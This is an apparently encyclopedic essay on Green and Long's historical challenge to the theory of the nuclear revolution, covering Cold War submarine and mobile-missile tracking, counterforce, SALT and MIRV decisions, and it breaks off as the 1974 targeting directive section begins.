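# Green and Long's historical case against the theory of the nuclear revolution

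## What the theory of the nuclear revolution predicts, and the arms race it has to explain

The theory of the nuclear revolution is a theory in international relations about how nuclear weapons change rivalry between great powers. It starts from the military claim that once each of two states can destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, neither can win a war between them. According to the theory, more and better nuclear weapons then give neither side an advantage, and relations between the two should grow calmer. Bernard Brodie sketched the idea in 1946, and the political scientists Robert Jervis, Kenneth Waltz and Charles Glaser developed it into a theory late in the Cold War. It became the standard view among scholars. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union, the two states it was mainly about, kept competing in nuclear arms long after each had thousands of warheads.

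The American scholars Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green base their case against the theory on that mismatch. Green is a political scientist who has taught at the University of Cincinnati, and Long has advised the US Joint Staff on nuclear policy. In "Stalking the Secure Second Strike" (2015), they argued that American intelligence could find Soviet submarines and mobile missiles far better than scholars had believed. In "The MAD Who Wasn't There" (2017), they examined Soviet leaders, who feared for the future of their deterrent. Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) argues that American leaders chose to keep competing between 1969 and 1979 because they expected even a partial advantage to be useful.

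### Striking second

A country can deter an attack without owning as many weapons as its enemy. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, made this point in his 1958 paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. One outdated atomic bomb might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles, so deterrence requires "a capability to strike second". Strategists now call this a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage.

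When both rivals have a secure second strike, they live in mutual assured destruction, or MAD. In Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable* on Jervis's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, credits the acronym to Don Brennan, a believer in missile defence who wanted to show how crazy the arrangement was. Jervis embraced the term and replied that MAD was "a fact, not a policy", meaning that two societies can be at each other's mercy whatever targets their generals have chosen.

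A state that dislikes this condition can try to reduce the harm the enemy's weapons could do, which strategists call damage limitation. According to Green, there are only two ways to do this in an all-out war. One is counterforce, which means attacking the enemy's nuclear forces and their command systems rather than its cities. The other is defence, using missile interceptors or shelters for the population. The most ambitious form of counterforce is a disarming first strike, which destroys so much of the enemy's arsenal that it cannot retaliate effectively.

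Jervis thought partial success would be worth nothing. Strategists such as Paul Nitze and Colin Gray defined winning as ending the war in a better position than the enemy, and Jervis objected that this standard leaves out whether the winner would also regret having fought. Green is less sure that states reason as Jervis did. Replying to critics in *Roundtable XXIII-11*, by Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), he wrote that he would not be surprised if a typical great power tolerated millions of deaths, provided it survived the war as a coherent, organised state and its rival did not. Nobody has evidence that could settle this question, and much of the later disagreement stems from it.

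### Three premises

The theory's first premise is that a state can protect its retaliatory forces more cheaply and easily than an enemy can threaten them. Glaser gave the reasons in Gavin's roundtable. A thermonuclear weapon can destroy a vast area, and a rich state can afford thousands of them and spread them across several kinds of base, some mobile. The targets for retaliation are few, because a modern society depends on somewhere between tens and a few hundred cities, industrial centres and critical hubs.

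A large arsenal is hard to disarm. If a state owns *N* warheads and needs *R* of them to survive and reach their targets, an attacker must destroy more than a fraction 1 − *R*/*N* of the force. Each superpower deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads. If 200 are enough for retaliation, the attacker has to destroy over 98 per cent of them, or over 99 per cent if the defender doubles its arsenal. This calculation somewhat overstates the defender's security, because warheads are not all hidden separately. A submarine carries many, and an attacker who finds and destroys it removes them all. An attacker who destroys the command system may also keep the surviving warheads from being fired. The premise of assured retaliation therefore holds only as long as the carriers stay hidden or protected and the orders get through.

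The second premise, that stalemate lasts, follows from this. Green uses "nuclear stalemate" for the military deadlock that MAD produces. Jervis expected it to persist because neither superpower would let the other gain a decisive advantage, nuclear arms were not very expensive, and the American lead in technology was not great enough to keep important systems out of Soviet hands. As Glaser stresses, this means that a capable state can keep its second-strike capability if it responds to new threats, not that its force stays safe by itself.

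The third premise concerns resolve, the willingness to run risks for what is at stake. Since neither side can win by fighting, a crisis becomes a test of resolve, and the theory holds that the state defending the existing order has the advantage. Jervis argued that the defender usually values the disputed thing more and that the challenger has to take the first dangerous step. He also argued that even a small demand makes the defender wonder where the demands will stop, so it resists more firmly.

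The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling had studied how a contest of nerve would work. No sane leader can credibly threaten national suicide, but a leader can take steps that raise the chance of events running out of control. Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of four books critical of the theory, points out that this is difficult to reconcile with the theory's prediction of peace, because war becomes more likely if both sides take such steps at once. And if resolve really favours the defender, it is hard to see why the defender would need to take them. Avey therefore treats competitive risk-taking as one possible consequence of stalemate rather than a foundation of the theory, which seems the more coherent reading.

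### What should follow, and what Washington did

Jervis listed the political consequences of the nuclear revolution: peace between the superpowers, rare crises, restraint in bargaining, a status quo that is easy to maintain, and political outcomes with little connection to the military balance. Much of this came about. Green concedes that there has been no nuclear war since Nagasaki and that nuclear-armed states have fought only two conventional wars with each other. But the calm could have other causes, including the Cold War's simple two-power structure and, later, economic interdependence. Weapons policy is a sharper test of the theory because its logic leaves governments less choice there.

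According to the theory, a state in a nuclear stalemate should cut its nuclear forces where it can and otherwise spend only on keeping them survivable. It should not buy weapons designed to destroy the enemy's missiles, since enough of the enemy's force would survive to retaliate anyway. Yet during the 1970s the United States invested heavily in missiles accurate enough to destroy hardened Soviet silos. It also pursued missile and civil defences at intervals.

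The strength of the prediction depends on how long the stalemate will last, as Glaser explains in Gavin's roundtable. If effective defence against nuclear attack is permanently impossible, the theory implies mild competition at most. If it is impossible only for a decade or two, rivals have reason to compete harder, and harder still if there is a small but realistic chance that one of them will break out of the stalemate. An arms race therefore counts against the theory only to the extent that the stalemate was secure.

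The theory's prediction about war plans is less clear. Green says in Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable*, a 2021 discussion of Green's book, that he expects a state in MAD to have something like the early American plan for general war, an all-or-nothing blow. Jervis and Glaser would disagree. In their view, mutual vulnerability does not require a state to aim only at cities or to fire everything at once, and Glaser sees many good reasons not to plan that way. Limited nuclear options therefore do not contradict the theory by themselves. But American planners increasingly used them to prepare for a protracted war, with command systems meant to keep working through it, surveillance to guide follow-up strikes, and nuclear attacks coordinated with conventional operations to win on the battlefield. That purpose does contradict the theory, because winning on the battlefield is of no use to a state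 whose cities the loser can still destroy.

If two states gain nothing from extra weapons, they might not bother with arms control treaties, since each can save money by stopping on its own. If they do negotiate, they should easily reach far-reaching agreements. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which ran from 1969 to 1979, capped forces at very high numbers. In Green's judgement they achieved little else, except possibly the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles. He calls Cold War arms control the *Seinfeld* of great-power politics, "a wildly popular show about nothing". Miller (1980), in *What is Nuclear Superiority?*, observed that at the end of the decade President Carter's Directive 59 emphasised counterforce targeting while the second SALT treaty languished in the Senate.

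The exception matters more than the joke about *Seinfeld* suggests. A government that agrees to leave its population open to missiles is doing what the theory recommends, and Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, credits the 1972 treaty and its successors with preventing an even more wasteful race. But while the United States signed away defences, it also kept improving its ability to destroy silos, which does not fit the theory.

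### Pure MAD and Parochial MAD

The theory's advocates knew about this record and had an explanation for it. Green calls the theory's account of how rational states behave under stalemate, with the three predictions above, "Pure MAD." He uses "Parochial MAD" for the claim that domestic interests kept the United States from behaving that way: armed services that wanted autonomy and larger budgets, politicians with weapons plants in their districts, and hawkish factions that wanted to advance an ideology. On this account, political leaders understood that further competition was pointless but lost control of policy to people below them.

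Green complains that scholars usually added the second part after the fact. He says that once they had concluded the arms race made no sense, they attributed it to the most readily available irrational cause and seldom checked that explanation against the documents. In the roundtable by Talmadge and colleagues, Marc Trachtenberg, a historian who admires the book, cautions that Pure MAD is "something of an artificial construct", because even the theory's firmest believers knew that both superpowers were seeking an advantage. Trachtenberg thinks the important comparison is between Parochial MAD and Green's own explanation.

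Which explanation is right affects what we should expect of other nuclear rivals. If domestic interests drove the arms race, rivals should get along fairly quietly once somebody restrains their arms lobbies, but if leaders had sound strategic reasons for it, other rivals will have them too.

### Advice or forecast?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks Green is testing the wrong thing. He points out in Mahnken's roundtable that Waltz, Jervis and Glaser never claimed that Washington followed their advice, and complained that it did not. In his 1990 article *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz wrote that scholars and policy makers had "yet to grasp" what nuclear weapons implied. Sagan concludes that they offered "a normative theory, not a predictive theory", and that evidence that leaders ignored it cannot refute it. He would rather ask whether American counterforce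 made accidental war more likely by giving each side reason to fear that the other was about to strike first.

Perkovich, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, goes further and accuses Green of attacking a straw man. His main evidence is Green's statement, on the first page of the book, that MAD "drains all of the competition out of the international system". Perkovich replies that nobody who watched the news from Vietnam, Angola or Afghanistan could have believed that. In his reading, the theory is that nuclear competition "should wane, not that it will". He also points out that Green cuts short a passage from Jervis, leaving out the next sentence, which allows for crises started by local actors in peripheral areas. That is a fair description of much of the Cold War.

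Perkovich is right about that first-page sentence. His charge is weaker against the rest of the book, and the best evidence comes from Glaser, whose own work the book criticizes. In the roundtable by Talmadge and colleagues, Glaser says that Green took care not to set up a straw man. He objects to only one overstatement, the idea that states in MAD "can afford to ignore their opponent's buildup". Glaser says a state whose retaliatory force is in danger should respond vigorously, which is why he and others wanted the United States to keep several kinds of delivery system. Green answers that his sentence goes on to allow investment in survivability as a hedge, and that the two of them barely disagree. The missing line from Jervis is about where crises happen and does not explain why a state in MAD would buy missiles designed to destroy silos.

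Green replies to Sagan that prescriptive theories still make predictions. Anyone who offers MAD as advice is committed to the claims that no rational alternative exists and that some irrational influence must explain why leaders did not follow it. Historians can check both claims. Green quotes the theory's proponents to show that they did hold such views about arms races. Waltz called strategic arms races "pointless" and nuclear balances "inherently stable". Jervis wrote that if one side acquires more than a second-strike capability, "the other need not respond since its security is not threatened". McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, described further spending as tens of billions of dollars for nothing. Glaser held that nuclear weapons "essentially eliminate the security dilemma", the process by which one state's precautions frighten another into arming.

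These quotations prove less than Green wants, but they still seriously weaken the theory. "Pointless", "need not" and "for nothing" are judgments about what is sensible, and such judgments can be right even if people acted otherwise. Jervis's list of consequences does not mention arms races. Waltz came closer to a forecast in 1981, though a guarded one. Arms Control Wonk (2009) lists among his claims that possession of nuclear weapons "may slow arms races down". But each judgment depends on a factual claim, that the other side need not respond *because* its security is not threatened. Avey makes the same observation about the theory's defenders in general, who based their advice on what they took to be an underlying strategic reality. If the reality was different, the advice loses its basis, whether or not anybody meant it as a prediction.

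Green's second claim needs more care, because leaders can ignore advice without pressure from a lobby. Jervis attributed much of the problem to "conventionalization", the habit of thinking about nuclear weapons using ideas that predate them. Leaders can make this intellectual mistake sincerely. Evidence that presidents and their advisers wanted the arms race would therefore count heavily against Parochial MAD, but it would not refute Jervis's explanation. To do that, Green has to show that the leaders' reasons were good.

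Looking back on his book in Gavin's roundtable, Jervis conceded more to the critics than his defenders did. He acknowledged a "significant tension between the prescriptive and descriptive aspects" of his analysis. He said he had played it down because he was trying to change American policy, and dwelling on how thoroughly policymakers rejected his theory would have made that harder. He also recalled not giving full attention to a question from James Schlesinger, a defense secretary in the 1970s: if MAD made the world so stable, why was the search for limited nuclear options dangerous as well as wasteful? Green thinks Pure MAD has to answer that it was only wasteful. If so, the test Sagan proposes would bear on a warning that the theory's authors attached to it, but not on the theory's account of stalemate.

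Jervis was even blunter about the facts behind the advice. He said that he and Waltz had "simply assumed" that missiles, bombers and submarines gave both superpowers secure second-strike capabilities that they could easily keep. He now accepted that this had not been true of the Soviet Union.

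## Could the United States find Soviet submarines and mobile missiles?

The assumption Jervis abandoned was about intelligence as much as weapons. Scholars accepted that American missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy silos. But they thought nobody could aim at a moving weapon, so missiles on submarines, trucks and trains would always survive to retaliate. Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that American intelligence was far better at finding such weapons than most experts believed.

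Long and Green limit this claim, because an attacker has to do more than find a weapon. During the 1960s the Soviet Union hardened its silos and cut the time it needed to launch from hours to minutes. Long and Green "take no position" on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular date, and they do not claim that the United States ever had decisive superiority. Ross (2015) goes further than they do in *Article Review 41*, a largely admiring review, when he summarizes them as showing that a lack of intelligence "is not an obstacle" to a first strike.

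Long and Green begin with a precedent from the 1950s, when most analysts at RAND thought the United States could not locate Soviet air bases because the country was so large and closed. Yet American interrogators had already questioned more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and spy planes and satellites later photographed the bases. Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst with access to the secret intelligence, complained in 1960 that his colleagues looked like "babes in the woods" to Air Force audiences who knew better. This precedent is a good reason to distrust later experts who also lacked access, but because air bases don't move, it isn't evidence about submarines.

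### Listening for submarines

The United States found Soviet submarines mainly by listening for them. The boats were fairly loud, and the US Navy knew where to listen. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the boats had to sail from their northern bases into the Atlantic through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to threaten American cities.

The Navy exploited this with the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of microphones on the seabed. SOSUS relied on a layer of the deep ocean where sound travels slowest. Sound moves faster above this layer, where the water is warmer, and below it, where the pressure is higher. Sound waves bend towards the slowest layer, so a noise within it keeps curving back and can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. Signal processing then separated the submarine's sound from the background noise.

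SOSUS could locate a Soviet submarine only roughly, so the Navy sent patrol aircraft or a quiet attack submarine to search the area. The attack submarine could then trail the Soviet boat, sometimes for its whole patrol. If it lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the Soviet boat again and direct the attack submarine back to it. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with the boats they were trailing at least three times.

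In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home, so they did not have to pass through the gap. The Soviet navy could protect them in these waters, known as bastions, which were also too shallow to have the deep layer that carried sound so far. American submarines would now have to go into the bastions to search for them, and civilian analysts were very sceptical that they could.

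The Navy had several ways to track Soviet submarines. An attack submarine could pick up a Delta as it left port and follow it. Ships of the Surveillance Towed Array Sensor System (SURTASS) pulled long lines of sensitive microphones much closer to the bastions than the fixed arrays were, and crews could quickly lay portable sensors to make a temporary network. The United States also used signals intelligence, the interception of communications. It reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, and learned about tactics, maintenance problems and the timing of patrols. Analysts combined all this in a daily report on the location and status of Soviet submarines.

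### How good are the witnesses?

The boldest claim about the results comes from an anonymous source. In his book, Green quotes a very senior former intelligence official, who told him and a co-author that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed the entire deployed Soviet submarine fleet "on a signal". Trachtenberg singles out the remark in the roundtable by Talmadge and colleagues. Green describes the official as among the most cautious people he spoke to about the undersea balance, but readers have to take that on trust. The official was also recalling, decades later, something the Navy never had to do. The remark covers only submarines on patrol, and more could have put to sea in a crisis, leaving the Navy with more boats to follow.

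Long and Green also cite a named witness, Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s. He recalled that the Navy could identify individual Soviet submarines in port or at sea. He felt it could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice, though this is a weaker claim than being able to destroy all of them. His testimony matters because the Deltas could already stay in the bastions by then.

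Historians cannot yet settle the question from documents. Green says that anti-submarine warfare was among the government's most closely held secrets, and that he has never seen a document that discusses it in any analytic detail. That secrecy helps explain why Long and Green so often use "surely", "suggestive", "likely" and "could have", wording that Ross expects critics to attack. They write, for example, that the cable taps "surely contributed substantially" to tracking. The hedges weaken the case less for submarines in the early 1970s, because that case also rests on published naval history and on the collisions.

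### An invented example with five submarines

Even a precise detection rate would not settle the argument. As a made-up example, suppose five Soviet submarines are at sea, the United States finds each one independently with probability *p*, and it destroys every one it finds. The chance that it destroys all five is *p*⁵, so the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − *p*⁵. That is about 97 per cent if *p* is 0.5 and about 41 per cent if *p* is 0.9.

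A defender of the nuclear revolution can argue that even with a superb tracking system, an American president would face a 41 per cent chance that at least one of five submarines, carrying many warheads, survived. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying all five, the Navy would need to find each boat about 99 per cent of the time. But Green can reply that Soviet planners who could once be 97 per cent sure that a submarine would survive can now be only 41 per cent sure, and they may not know how good American tracking has become.

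The result also depends on whether the detections are independent. If the Americans find submarines by reading one code, they may find all of them while they can read it and none after the Soviet navy changes it. In that extreme case, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − *p*.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Detections | Chance that at least one escapes | Average number that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
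| 0.5 | Independent | 97% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | All or none | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | Independent | 41% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | All or none | 10% | 0.5 |

A shared weakness therefore makes it much more likely that all the boats are found, and also more likely that none are, although the average number of survivors stays the same. With *p* at 0.9, all five boats escape one time in ten if detections are all or none, and one time in 100,000 if they are independent. A shortage of attack submarines has the opposite effect. If four of them have to trail five targets and each can follow only one, at least one target always escapes.

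### Hunting mobile missiles

The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, an ICBM that travels by road, in 1985, and later put the larger SS-24 on trains. In July 1985 the Reagan administration ordered the development "on an urgent basis" of a capability to attack such targets. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, the requirement was to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force.

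A satellite photograph is of little use once the missile has moved, so American analysts tried to learn the habits of the missile units. A launcher usually travelled with a command vehicle, a supply vehicle with a field kitchen, a fuel tanker and guards, and their crews might talk by radio. Satellites that picked up the same signal could place it within an area several kilometres across. Reading the messages could give a much more precise position, though analysts might first have to break a code. If a unit kept reporting from the same numbered site, they could eventually match the number to a place on the map. The SS-25's weight also helped, because only some roads could carry a vehicle of about 100 tons.

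The attacker then had to strike before the missile moved. If analysts knew only its rough position, the United States would have to cover a large area with nuclear explosions. A 1988 Air Force study concluded that new procedures could cut the time to retarget ten Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBMs, to just under 12 minutes. The Pentagon also worked on a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously, but cancelled it when the Cold War ended.

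The evidence that these efforts worked against mobile missiles is weaker than the evidence for submarines. Long and Green cite reports that the United States intercepted communications from the SS-24 and from the SS-20, a shorter-range mobile missile. They infer that the same techniques "would likely have been effective" against the SS-25. The NSA history has two pages on the agency's contribution, but censors removed all of it. Ross's point about hedged wording seriously weakens Long and Green's argument here, because they hedge on the main question.

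Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, a study based on Soviet archives, lists 288 SS-25s in 1990. Even if the United States had destroyed 50 to 75 per cent of them, the government's own standard for success, 72 to 144 would have survived, each with one thermonuclear warhead.

Long and Green think the 1991 Gulf War, which sceptics often cite, is a misleading comparison. The United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles without one confirmed hit on a launcher. But American analysts had not mapped the Scud units beforehand, and the Iraqis communicated by landline and courier. The aircraft carried conventional bombs, which must land much closer to the target than a nuclear warhead, and commanders accepted little risk. A Scud and its launcher also weigh about 40 tons together, less than half as much as an SS-25 and its launcher.

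These are good reasons to expect a nuclear hunt to go better than the Scud hunt. But Iraq's use of couriers showed that missile units can stay off the radio. Long and Green reply that a government running its nuclear force this way would have to let local commanders decide when to fire, or accept that orders would arrive slowly and might never arrive after an attack. They add that American technology has improved a great deal since 1991. The United States now has a stealthy drone, the RQ-170, sensors small enough to disguise as rocks, and a system that combines intercepts from the ground, aircraft and satellites in real time.

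### How much would have survived?

In 1972 the National Security Council staff analysed a proposed new warhead for Minuteman and found that a first strike using it could leave the Soviet Union with only 35 of its about 1,300 ICBMs, a loss of roughly 97 per cent. The analysis left out missiles on submarines because, as Green explains in the roundtable by Talmadge and colleagues, the staff were judging a warhead that could not attack submarines at sea. He adds that the analysis was an attempt to undermine the administration's policy, so the staff may have had a reason to make the weapon look dangerously effective.

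The second estimate covered the whole arsenal. In November 1976 State Department officials told Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that an American first strike in the mid-1980s could destroy nearly 90 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads, assuming the United States had deployed the M-X, a new and more accurate ICBM. They called this "a reasonably close approximation of a disarming first strike".

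The passage Green quotes gives no total number of warheads, but other projections allow a minimum estimate. According to Podvig, American forecasts made between 1975 and 1979 expected the Soviet Union to have 6,500 to 9,000 warheads on its ICBMs. A tenth of that is 650 to 900, and the true remainder would have been higher because submarines and bombers also carried warheads. Even 650 is more than three times the 200 that the earlier calculation allowed for retaliation. It is hard to call such an attack close to disarming unless it also kept many of the surviving warheads from being used. One source that Long and Green cite reports that American intelligence once found a way to block orders from the Soviet high command to its nuclear forces, though the Soviets apparently fixed the weakness.

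Glaser's main reply to Green is that Soviet submarines were most exposed while Soviet ICBMs were still highly survivable, and that by the time the ICBMs became vulnerable, the Soviet Union had improved its submarines and begun to deploy mobile missiles. An attacker needed the submarines and the ICBMs to be vulnerable at the same time. Podvig's figures support this for 1979, when an American first strike could be expected to leave about 300 Soviet ICBMs intact. More than 200 of these carried at least four warheads each, for a total of over 800 warheads, not counting those on submarines.

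But "highly survivable" overstates the resilience of a force that would have lost almost four fifths of its missiles. American intelligence had estimated in 1978 that about 650 would survive, partly because it thought Soviet silos were much stronger than they were. Podvig also thinks the number that would have survived fell steadily after 1979 as American missiles improved. Glaser himself doubts that the mobile missiles were an adequate answer, since there were too few of them and their crews operated in ways that made the missiles easier to find.

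The American arsenal was safer than the Soviet one. Green and Glaser agree that American submarines were highly survivable, but Green emphasises that the ICBMs, bombers and command system had serious weaknesses. Glaser answers that analysts knew about these weaknesses at the time, and that the best attack on either the bombers or the ICBMs would have given enough warning to launch the other. Washington's fear for its own ICBMs was also exaggerated. Podvig found that Soviet missiles of the early 1980s were much less accurate than American intelligence believed. It had credited them with an ability to destroy Minuteman silos that they barely reached a decade later, in 1991.

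### What Soviet leaders feared and did

In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published a 1995 study for the Pentagon based on interviews with former Soviet officers and weapons specialists. Virtually all of them said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. They did not think the nuclear balance was stable, even when the Soviet Union had more ICBMs.

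Soviet fear of an American attack is weaker support for Green than it first appears, because a government can fear an attack without believing that the attack would disarm it. Some officials' fear came from satellite photographs of American silos, not from American skill at finding Soviet submarines. The silos looked so poorly protected that their missiles seemed meant to be fired first.

Long and Green's 2017 article, *The MAD Who Wasn't There*, deals more directly with retaliation. In the roundtable by Talmadge and colleagues, Green draws on it to argue that the mere prospect of losing their assured destruction capability led Soviet leaders to work hard to keep it. He also cites it when he gives Soviet behaviour during the "war scare" of the early 1980s as an example of a state becoming more cautious because it was unsure what it had missed.

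Soviet behaviour fits this account. Moscow had a spy ring inside the US Navy, so it may have known more about American submarine hunting than Western scholars did. The naval historian Owen Coté infers from its behaviour that it took the threat seriously. On land, Soviet leaders decided around 1970, after a dispute known as the "small civil war", to move from vulnerable missiles to ones that could survive an attack. They hardened silos and electronics, began work on the SS-25 in 1977, and built warning and command systems that would let them retaliate during or after an attack. Podvig attributes the size of the build-up to the inertia of the Soviet arms industry, but that explains the number of missiles better than the effort to make them survivable.

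Sagan points out in Mahnken's roundtable that the United States also benefited when the Soviet Union pulled its submarines back to the bastions. Missiles fired from there would take longer to arrive than missiles fired from near the American coast, which gave American bombers and command aircraft more time to take off. By hunting Soviet submarines, the United States may therefore have made its own ability to retaliate more secure while threatening the Soviet Union's. Green accepts that competition can have such effects, but notes that the older Yankee-class submarines, which had to come closer to the American coast, never stopped patrolling.

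Soviet doubts about the future do not prove that the danger was real. In her archival dissertation, *Hope Springs Eternal*, Milne (2017) found no clear or constant consensus in Moscow or Washington that mutual vulnerability would last. But Milne thinks the technical basis for a very durable balance existed by the early to mid-1960s, so in her view the leaders were more doubtful than the technology justified.

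Glaser now concedes that some Soviet doubts were probably justified. He admits "somewhat reluctantly" that this contradicts the theory he helped develop. He still believes the Soviet Union kept its ability to destroy the United States throughout the Cold War. Green agrees, and says the United States came close to escaping the stalemate but never did.

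## Why American leaders kept competing under stalemate

Green thinks a state can gain from trying to escape a nuclear stalemate even if it fails, so he doesn't think the United States wasted the money it spent trying. He has to show that American leaders chose to compete, that they had good reasons, and that competing brought benefits. His evidence that they chose to compete is much better than his evidence that it helped.

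### Gaining without escaping

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear, such as surviving a surprise attack and getting through the enemy's defences. He saw no value in clearing only some of them, since a force that fails at one cannot retaliate. Green argues that a state still gains something whenever it makes a single hurdle harder for its rival, even if the rival clears all six. The rival can retaliate today but has to worry about the future, and that worry may change its behaviour. In the roundtable by Talmadge and colleagues, Trachtenberg calls this argument perhaps the book's most important contribution to theory.

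Green calls the nuclear balance delicate, partly because small technical improvements, such as a more accurate missile or a quieter submarine, can make the outcome of a nuclear war much less certain. The balance also depends on perception. As Green explains in Mahnken's roundtable, a government that correctly believes in stalemate has good reason to back down in a crisis, while one that wrongly thinks it has the upper hand has every reason to hold firm. American intelligence worried that Soviet leaders were making this mistake. According to a 1975 estimate, they probably expected their shelters to save enough officials to keep the country going. If so, Washington could not rely on mutual vulnerability to restrain them, and it had a reason to threaten their hopes of winning.

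Green thinks competition can bring four benefits in peacetime. A rival that is less sure of its deterrent should start fewer crises. It may also have to divert money from more threatening weapons to protect the ones it has, and it may make quiet diplomatic concessions. Allies who depend on the stronger state for protection should trust it more.

A government still has to compare these benefits with those of arms control. Green explains Washington's preference by comparative constitutional fitness, which is how well a state's domestic institutions let it race and negotiate relative to its rival. He took the idea from David D'Lugo and Ronald Rogowski, who used it to study the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War. The Soviet government could devote a large share of the economy to weapons and build them in great numbers. The United States was better at turning advanced technology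 into military power, but its leaders doubted that a democracy could win a race in numbers.

Washington could therefore build better weapons and seek arms control at the same time. A treaty that capped the number of weapons would hold the Soviet Union back where it was strong, as long as the treaty left the United States free to improve its technology. Vipin Narang, a political scientist who reviewed the book, says "parity is your best friend" if you have the better weapons.

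### The refusal to ban MIRV

Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) are warheads carried on one missile that can each be aimed at a different target. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and a warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys about 800 silos and has no missiles left. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can send two warheads at every silo by firing 667 missiles. If the warheads succeed or fail independently, they destroy about 960 silos, and the attacker still has 333 missiles.

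A limit on missile numbers does not remove this advantage. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, a study of the 1980s arms talks, notes that Schelling thought the limit agreed in 1972 made matters worse. It restricted the number of launchers, which are the targets, but let each side keep adding warheads.

A ban on MIRV would have had to begin with a halt to testing. In July 1969 Gerard Smith, director of the arms control agency and chief American negotiator, proposed that both sides suspend MIRV tests early in the talks if the Soviet Union agreed not to start building more ICBMs or submarine missiles. General Earle Wheeler opposed the idea in his *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1969) to Defense Secretary Melvin Laird. Wheeler accepted that the United States could detect Soviet flight tests of the kind it had already seen, but he doubted it could find out how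 many deployed missiles carried MIRVs.

President Nixon himself was not committed to mutual vulnerability. According to the State Department's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting* for February 1969, General Wheeler said he would support a missile defence that gave the United States a first-strike capability, "destabilizing or not". Nixon replied, "Wouldn't bother me either." He also asked his staff to leave out the option of a minimal deterrent, although he wanted their review to look at it. But David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, called dominance "damn near impossible", partly because the United States could not destroy Soviet submarines. An intelligence official later told Green that the Navy could have sunk the deployed Soviet submarine fleet in the 1970s. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless tracking improved quickly or Packard did not know how good it was.

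In June Nixon asked Wheeler why the United States should not stop testing for a year, and whether MIRV mattered because it could hit more targets. Wheeler said it did. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Nixon then remarked that "First strike, counterforce can be an asset." The minutes are only rough notes, and Nixon had just said that it all came down to diplomacy. He evidently saw political value in counterforce, but he did not explain how it would work.

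Green argues that Nixon and his advisers rejected a pause in testing because they thought they would be unable to end it. They feared that Congress might refuse to let tests resume even if the Soviet Union cheated, and that Moscow could meanwhile drag out the talks and catch up. Kissinger, then national security adviser, held this view, as did Laird, Packard and Secretary of State William Rogers. Even Smith admitted that a pause "may be very difficult to get out of". They had reason to worry about Congress, since the House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments reported that 113 members had sponsored resolutions for a moratorium.

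Glaser thinks Green underrates the military's influence. The Senate has to approve treaties, and presidents believed they needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to win the vote. Smith later wrote that controlling MIRV could have lost the talks crucial military support in both capitals. According to another account, Kissinger dropped limits on MIRV because the Pentagon strongly opposed them. Green replies that Smith was defending a policy he had lost, and that the account of Kissinger's motives comes secondhand from an anonymous source.

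The documents do not settle this as clearly as Green suggests, because the generals and the civilians gave many of the same reasons. Wheeler also warned that Moscow would delay, and reminded Laird that the Soviets had abandoned an earlier pause in nuclear testing without warning in 1961. But the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* records that in 1969 Nixon's civilian advisers at the State Department and the arms control agency preferred more comprehensive limits that the Joint Chiefs called militarily unacceptable. As late as March 1970, Spiers, a State Department official, argued in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* that a MIRV ban would serve American security best, but Nixon kept MIRV after hearing both sides.

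Fear of Congress explains why he refused a pause, but it does not show that he wanted an advantage. Better evidence that he wanted one comes from 1973, when Kissinger listed possible limits in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Under one option, the Soviet Union would have more missiles but no MIRVs on its ICBMs, while the United States would keep its lead in MIRVs and its new Trident submarine programme. This is what Green's theory predicts. Not all of Kissinger's colleagues valued this lead. When Kissinger suggested a similar trade, Schlesinger called MIRVs "a lot of crap", according to *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, a volume of the Pentagon's official history by the OSD Historical Office. Schlesinger thought a lead in MIRVs meant little unless the missiles were also accurate and could carry heavy payloads.

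### The 1974 targeting directive

The second decision was about how to fight a nuclear war. In 1973, the American plan for general war had five attack options, and the smallest used 2,500 warheads, according to the State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*. No president had ever given guidance on planning for a nuclear conflict. A White House memorandum in the State Department's *National Security Policy* collection says the Joint Chiefs had written the only options at the national level.

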